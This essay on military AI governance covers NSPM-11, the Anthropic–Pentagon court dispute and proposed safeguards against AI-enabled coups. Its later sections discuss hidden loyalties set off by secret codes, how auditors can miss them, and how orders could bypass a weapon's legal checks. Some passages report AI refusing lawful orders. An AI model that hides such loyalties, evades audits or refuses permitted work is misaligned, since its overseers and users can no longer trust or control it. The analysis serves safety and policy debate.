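The memorandum says little about what the new rules should require of operators. It says AI systems should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A commander who reviewed each day's strikes in the evening and adjusted the software might meet that definition, even if nobody could have stopped any of the strikes.

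Under the memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable" for obligations about censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. A commander whose drones mistakenly hit a school abroad would have to answer for it under other rules. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, describes even the promises about civil liberties as "lip service".

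The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum doesn't require the agency to tell Congress.

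NSPM-11 also cancelled the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the associated guidance, which had listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid, including removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. The cancellation shows how quickly a president can remove a limit that another president set, though it doesn't mean that anyone plans to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

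A statute would be harder to remove. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would write a requirement for human judgment into law, make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress and limit the role of AI in nuclear weapons. The draft is not binding, and the annual defence bill often changes before both chambers agree on a final text. Incident reports could matter most, because legislators now learn about many failures from journalists. The duty to report would have to include decision-support systems to cover a case like the strike on the school in Minab.

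### Britain and France

Britain's policy resembles the American one. Its Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This is weaker than the constant human control that a minister had earlier promised parliament. The ministry thinks that requiring a person to supervise every attack as it happens could unnecessarily constrain, for example, a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles. People might instead control the system by setting its limits beforehand.

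France's promise not to develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons sounds stricter. But in 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee defined these narrowly, as weapons that can change the rules or framework of their own mission without a person's approval. It accepted weapons that make some decisions on their own within limits set by a commander. This may explain why France complained in September that the UN experts' text no longer limited weapons changing their own missions.

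None of the three countries clearly forbids the 50 drones. American officials would have to review the drones twice. British officials would ask whether the human involvement suited the circumstances, and two hours over inhabited land might fail that test. The drones would not count as fully autonomous under the French definition, because a commander had set their targets, area and time. A ban on "fully autonomous" weapons can therefore permit more than a policy that has no ban but requires several people to approve each weapon.

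### The two uses Anthropic refused

American agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

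Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for objecting to the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare and in surveillance. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. More capable models might remove the first objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

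On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the provision. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that Claude is essential to it.

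Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The war with Iran began the following day, and American forces reportedly used Claude in it.

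The formal designation came on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, had written after the public announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Yet the next morning he sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. A district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under a 2010 law and to the wider bans. The other law, a 2018 statute on supply chains, sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

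| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | Washington | Refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Ruled the designation under the 2010 law and the wider bans unlawful |
| 25 September | Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, by 2 to 1 |

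In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin saw no sign that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had largely dropped Michael's argument about sabotage and relied on its lack of "trust" in the company. It had also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, which is odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. Anthropic lost on a separation-of-powers claim and on some claims against individual agencies.

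Lin accepted that the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract and bought from any other supplier it liked. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But she rejected the attempt to make other agencies and companies shun Anthropic too.

The Washington judges deferred more to the government from the start. In April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the May hearing, two of them suggested that AI's unpredictability could itself justify the Pentagon's caution. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box."

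That argument is too broad, because it would apply equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

The September majority had a better argument, which was specific to Anthropic. It concluded that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. The courts may have differed partly because the 2018 law refers to sabotage by "any person", while the older one requires an adversary. But both laws describe sabotage and similar acts, and telling a customer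 in advance what you won't do bears little resemblance to sabotage.

CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity also supported Anthropic, according to the filings listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

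On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

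Both decisions can stand for now because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't make those contractors drop Anthropic for unrelated work. Trump's ban on other agencies using Claude remains unlawful under Lin's ruling.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic.

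OpenAI said its agreement protected much the same limits that Anthropic wanted. The contract language it published lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause may forbid very little, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to control every attack. If the Pentagon loosens the directive, the clause could forbid even less without any change to the contract.

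Other parts of the deal may restrain the Pentagon more. OpenAI said its models would run only on cloud servers, with its own safety systems and some of its staff involved. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a cloud server, so this would keep the models out of the weapons that most need to act alone. The restriction would do much less to prevent someone at headquarters from using a model to send targets to drones that are still connected. Lin's ruling describes a leaked memo in which Amodei told his employees that the agreed safety layer was "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, but he was right to look closely at who enforces such limits.

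Anthropic's terms also had large gaps. They didn't stop Claude from helping people choose targets, so they would have allowed its reported use in planning strikes on Iran. A tired officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets is not engaged in "lethal autonomous warfare", even if he misses nearly all the mistakes. The company's limit on surveillance protected only Americans. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or an admission.

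### Should a supplier have a say?

One argument for leaving these decisions to the government is that voters can remove a president, and legislators can question a defense secretary or cut his budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Another is that if Anthropic is allowed to refuse to supply autonomous weapons because it thinks them unsafe, another supplier could refuse to help defend an ally because its chief executive likes the invader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the defense department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

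Thayer (2026) makes a practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier of essential technology keeps control over its lawful uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, granting exceptions by telephone would have been impractical in war, since a decision that took 20 minutes would be useless if missiles were ten minutes away.

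A supplier's refusal is more valuable when the law sets few limits. "All lawful uses" is reassuring only if the law forbids the uses people fear, and no American statute clearly requires a person to approve an attack. The closest thing to such a requirement is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Without such a law, a company's refusal can force a public argument that would otherwise not happen.

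The supplier may also know something about its product that the customer doesn't. It can refuse to approve an unsafe use without claiming authority over policy, just as an engineer can refuse to certify a bridge for heavy lorries. Part of Anthropic's case rested on this kind of knowledge, since Amodei based his objection to autonomous warfare on how the company's models behave and fail. The Pentagon could answer such an objection by testing Claude thoroughly and publishing some of the results. But a company has no special expertise in whether a democracy should use AI to watch its citizens.

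Refusal by suppliers is a weak check on the government, because the government needs only one supplier to agree. Suppose four companies could provide a suitable model and each has an 80% chance of refusing some dangerous use, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so the government would find a willing supplier about 59% of the time. With ten companies, it would find one about 89% of the time. NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from many suppliers, which protects the armed forces from depending on one company but also makes any single refusal matter less.

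Punishing companies that refuse would weaken the check further. A company may refuse if it risks losing only a $200 million contract, but it probably won't if it could lose every customer that also sells to the military, and its competitors will notice. The government can choose its suppliers without threatening their other business, so Lin's distinction between ending a contract and organising a boycott seems sound.

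Still, neither Anthropic's contract nor the Pentagon's would be as good as a law. Legislators could decide openly which uses to forbid, and the law would bind every supplier as well as the department. The argument for letting companies set limits gets weaker as legislatures set more of them.

### The off switch

Much of the dispute was about control that Anthropic didn't have over models it had already delivered. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a delivered model on the Pentagon's systems. Its usage policy was only a promise in a contract. Claude isn't updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic would have had to train a new model to change it, and the Pentagon would have tested that model before using it.

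A supplier can still build limits into a model before delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that its commercial version of Claude refused some requests without anyone at Anthropic intervening, and the company then worked with the agency to fix this. A similar refusal during an attack could be dangerous if commanders didn't expect it. According to Parloff (2026), the government raised the danger of undisclosed guardrails at the July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* in San Francisco. Disclosure and testing would address much of that concern. A model designed to refuse unlawful orders could also be a deliberate safeguard, if the government and the public knew how it worked.

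A real off switch would be more powerful but harder to justify. If a government turned its drones on its own people, the supplier could ground them all in minutes. It could also ground them during a legitimate defence against an invasion, or threaten to do so during a payment dispute. Whoever ran the company would hold a veto over the country's armed forces, and so might an employee with the right password or a foreign intelligence service that had stolen it. Making 10,000 drones depend on the same switch would also build in a common-mode failure, because one intruder could disable all of them.

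A private supplier has already restricted a military drone operation. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink satellite coverage to Crimea so that its sea drones could attack the Russian fleet there. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. His refusal may have prevented a dangerous escalation, but it may also have saved warships that went on firing missiles at Ukrainian cities. Either way, an unelected businessman made a decision about Ukraine's defence that its government could not appeal.

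NSPM-11 is therefore right to stop companies from keeping secret or unilateral control over weapons the state depends on. But if suppliers can't shut the weapons off, only the state's own commanders can, and a rule against outside interference offers no protection if those commanders misuse them.

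## How could automated forces be kept from serving one person or faction?

If suppliers can't switch off a state's weapons, protection against the commanders who control them has to come from the weapons' design or from other people in the government. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends both military AI that refuses to break the law and a command structure in which no single person directs enough weapons to seize power. Most of its proposals are untested, and some could make an army slower or easier to paralyse.

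Suppose 20,000 people are protesting peacefully outside a parliament, and the president orders 200 armed drones to drive them away. Human rights law forbids this. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 2020 that police must never use firearms simply to disperse an assembly, and that soldiers should not police assemblies. It urged great caution with remotely controlled weapons and ruled out fully autonomous ones. But the drones would still take off unless a safeguard in the machines or the chain of command stopped them.

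### The duty to disobey

Many countries require soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, meaning orders that any reasonable person would recognise as criminal. In October 1956 Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers who were coming home from work, unaware of a new curfew. An Israeli court convicted eight of the policemen even though they had followed orders, writing that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it.

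The duty is narrow. Walker Munro explains in *Superior Orders* that Australian soldiers may presume an order is lawful if it isn't clearly illegal and the superior who gives it is acting within his professional competence. If an order is ambiguous, they must ask for clarification, and if they get none, they must follow the laws of war.

Soldiers have reason to refuse unlawful orders out of fear of prison as well as conscience, but a drone can't be imprisoned. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an American prison warden who punishes a prisoner by withholding medicine he needs to save his sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for damages, but not an AI system doing the same job, because the law allows such suits only against a "person".

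The simplest way to preserve the duty is to keep a person in the loop. Two UN experts quoted by Human Rights Watch wanted police at assemblies to "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". If ten operators each controlled 20 of the president's drones, each refusal would ground 20 drones, but the president might find ten operators who would obey.

Lawmakers could also make it a crime to field a weapon that carries out manifestly unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and give AI agents legal duties of their own, without the rights of a person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. Under either approach, engineers would still have to build a machine that follows the law.

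### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term law-following AI for systems that are loyal to the people they serve but refuse to act illegally for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their master into trouble. Older proposals involved translating a few legal rules into computer code. Modern AI can read the law itself, so O'Keefe and colleagues want it to follow a wide range of existing laws.

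In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before giving an AI agent official power, governments should check that it obeys the law, including when someone tells it not to. They would bar AI from certain government roles unless it had been shown to follow the law, much as the US generally bars convicted felons from its armed forces.

Grimal and Pollard suggest in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that a future robot might refuse orders that seemed unethical, as well as those that seemed unlawful. Refusals on ethical grounds would be much harder to justify, because people disagree more about ethics than about whether the state may shoot peaceful protesters.

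A law-following system should reject the president's order if it has accurate information about the situation. But an official could give it a false report that the crowd was an armed militia, along with footage of an old riot. Human Rights Watch notes that peaceful protesters sometimes wear helmets or gas masks and carry mock weapons, so footage from the drones' own cameras might seem to support the lie.

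The computer on a small drone may also be able to recognise a truck but not judge whether an order is constitutional. The legal check would then have to run in the command software, and anyone who could send orders straight to the drones would bypass it.

Training may fail too. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that existing methods can't guarantee that an advanced AI agent will follow the law, even if its developers want it to. Forethought argued in 2025 that armed forces should wait for far more robust systems, because a single wrong response in the military might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

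### Speed and false refusals

Commanders have good reason to worry about weapons that refuse lawful orders. Suppose the legal software rejects 95% of clearly unlawful orders but also 1% of lawful ones. In a war with 100,000 lawful orders and ten unlawful ones, it would block about 1,000 lawful orders and nine or ten unlawful ones, so fewer than one refusal in 100 would be justified. Commanders would soon demand an override, which the president could use to turn the weapons on the crowd.

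The software would do much better if it checked only orders to use armed drones at home. If there were 200 such lawful orders and the same ten unlawful ones, it would wrongly block about two of the lawful orders, and more than four in five of its refusals would be justified.

Speed is another objection. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. A drone that has lost its link can't ask anyone to clarify an order, and a ship's gun that paused for a legal check might let a missile through. These are strong reasons to exempt weapons that shoot at missiles, but they hardly apply to the case of the protesters, where an hour's delay would do little harm.

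### Civilian control

A weapon programmed to reject some orders weakens elected leaders' control over the armed forces. Civilian control depends on officers obeying lawful orders they dislike. If mutinous troops attacked parliament and the drones wrongly rejected the president's order to defend it, they would help the coup. Someone could arrange this by changing the drones' rules beforehand. But if the drones never reject orders, whoever holds the command codes can use them for any purpose.

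A partial answer is to let a machine refuse orders but do nothing else. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to warn about machines that override people. A drone that could only reject an order, report it and return to base would be far less dangerous than HAL.

An automated weapon's power to refuse orders could also vary with its job. If drones wrongly refuse to attack a crowd, this does little harm because police can still protect the parliament, but a city may have no other protection if its air defences refuse to fire. It therefore makes sense to put strong limits on attacking people inside the country and much weaker ones on shooting down missiles.

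### Who would write the rules?

Forethought considers several ways for AI to interpret unclear rules and finds problems with all of them. AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but the writers might have intentions that nobody else could see in the text. It could predict how a court would decide, but if every weapon obeyed the court, the judges could stage a coup, whereas human soldiers would probably ignore judges who claimed to rule the country. AI could also interpret the text by itself, but it might then act on a loophole nobody had noticed. Forethought's firmest advice is to test the rules and the machines on a huge number of strange cases beforehand.

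Had software been in charge of President Yoon's troops during South Korea's martial law crisis, it would have had to judge within minutes whether his declaration was valid, a question the Constitutional Court took four months to settle. A rule against using force on lawmakers, whatever the president had declared, would have been much easier to apply.

The government giving the orders may also control the legal advice on whether they are lawful. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) raises this concern about the phrase "any lawful use", because its meaning depends on how an administration understands its obligations. If the justice ministry called protesters insurgents, an AI that followed the ministry's view might accept an order to attack them. Legislators could reduce this risk by writing the most important prohibitions themselves and publishing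 them.

American policy does not settle this question. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", but the published text has no provision for AI to refuse an unlawful order. The memorandum also requires AI to be steerable, meaning that people can shape its behaviour to pursue given objectives. Steerability is useful for safety, but a perfectly steerable weapon would serve a would-be dictator just as well.

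### Several keys

Nuclear weapons already have safeguards against one person acting alone. The US requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Coded locks called permissive action links prevent a crew or a thief from arming certain weapons without a code from higher command.

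These measures protect against rogue crews and thieves, but an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. To restrain a president, a lock would need at least one key that he didn't control.

Forethought suggests two ways to divide command of autonomous weapons. Lower-level officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general could use a large force only by giving orders through those officers. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only after several people had approved its orders, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones.

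If 20 officers each commanded ten of the 200 drones, the president could use the whole force only if all 20 obeyed. But if just five obeyed, he would still have 50 drones, enough to kill many people. Under the other arrangement, the drones might stay locked until the defence minister, the police chief and a judge had all entered codes.

The number of codes required makes a large difference. Suppose each of the three code holders has a 30% chance of refusing to attack the crowd, independently of the others.

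| Approval needed | Chance the attack goes ahead | Chance enough people are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 70% | 95% |
| Any two of the three | 78% | 99% |
| All three | 34% | 86% |

The last column assumes that each person is reachable 95% of the time. Compared with relying on one person, requiring any two of the three makes it easier to get approval in an emergency, but in this example it protects the protesters less. Requiring all three protects them much better but causes more delays. A state could require all three for attacks at home and let one officer approve air defence.

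A president might replace anyone who refused. On 20 October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left office. The next official in line, Robert Bork, fired the prosecutor that evening. Split authority works better if different institutions appoint the people with the keys, and if a replacement can't use a key until the legislature confirms the appointment.

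### Different suppliers and loyalty audits

Buying drones from several suppliers protects mainly against a secret loyalty in one company's AI, because the other suppliers' drones might be able to stop a coup. But different arms makers may use the same underlying AI model, so Forethought wants several AI developers involved too.

This does little for the protesters, because the president is giving the order openly. It could even help him find drones that will obey. Suppose the drones come from three suppliers, and each supplier's system has an independent 90% chance of rejecting the order. The chance that at least one system obeys is 27%, compared with 10% if all the drones use the same system. With three suppliers, though, he would probably get only part of the fleet.

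Auditors could test a system for loyalty to one person by sending it the same illegal order in different people's names. If it refused a general but obeyed the president, they would know whom it served. A loyalty that depends on a secret signal is much harder to find. If the signal were a ten-digit code, auditors who tried a million codes would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

Auditors need to see how developers made the system. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective. Teams with access to its training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model didn't. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors the training code and development records as well. It also suggests storing a hash of the finished model in several places to reveal any tampering.

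Legislators could learn from an audit, months before the protest, that the drones would obey an illegal order from the president. But the audit couldn't stop him if they ignored it, and a later software update could make its findings out of date.

### Records that others can read

The Human Rights Committee says states should record all use of force at assemblies and report it promptly. Records of drone use should include who gave the order, what information the software had and whether anyone overrode a refusal. Legislators and courts would need their own copies, because a president who controlled the only copy could delete or classify it.

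Records may deter the people who give and pass on orders, since those people could later go to prison. Forethought also wants AI to alert independent people immediately if someone asks it to help with a coup. Alerting a judge while drones are being armed might leave time to stop them, if the judge has a way to ground them.

American policy offers only some of the needed safeguards. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. That works when a junior officer misuses a weapon, but not when the misuse is ordered from the top of that chain.

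### Limits on use at home

Forethought tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could still fight abroad, or against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems at home, but only human forces could deal with an insurrection. A president's order for the weapons to fire on a crowd of citizens would then be illegal whether or not the crowd was peaceful, so the software would not have to determine whether it was.

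The president could evade the rule by calling the protesters foreign agents or by using human pilots. Forethought also warns that people might quickly convert general-purpose robots into weapons, so the limits should depend on what a machine can do rather than what its makers intended. Storing warheads far from cities, with another institution guarding them, would add a physical barrier that doesn't depend on software.

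A physical barrier is also visible to citizens. Human Rights Watch cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that tyrants could stay in power by threatening automated violence, without using much of it. Protesters who see armed drones overhead cannot know whether the software would refuse to fire, and many may go home.

### What states have adopted

Most existing safeguards apply to people or to nuclear weapons.

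| Safeguard | Existing examples | For autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unlawful orders | Many countries require it of soldiers | No known requirement |
| Split authority | American nuclear weapons | US officials share approval of certain new weapons, but not of each attack |
| Several suppliers | Common in military purchasing | NSPM-11 asks for AI from multiple vendors |
| Loyalty audits | Security checks on staff | No known requirement |
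| Open records | Police reports on the use of force | Congress receives annual reports on approved weapons |
| Limits at home | US law restricts the use of soldiers as police | The same law limits the troops who operate them, with exceptions |

The American rule about several suppliers wasn't written to prevent coups, so officials could follow it without making a coup harder. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

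Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but it expects many potential coup leaders to be opportunists who would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. Politicians who don't know who will control the weapons in ten years also have a reason to support limits now. A ban on using armed drones at home would be stronger if lifting it required a vote in the legislature and a three-day wait, because protesters would then have some warning.
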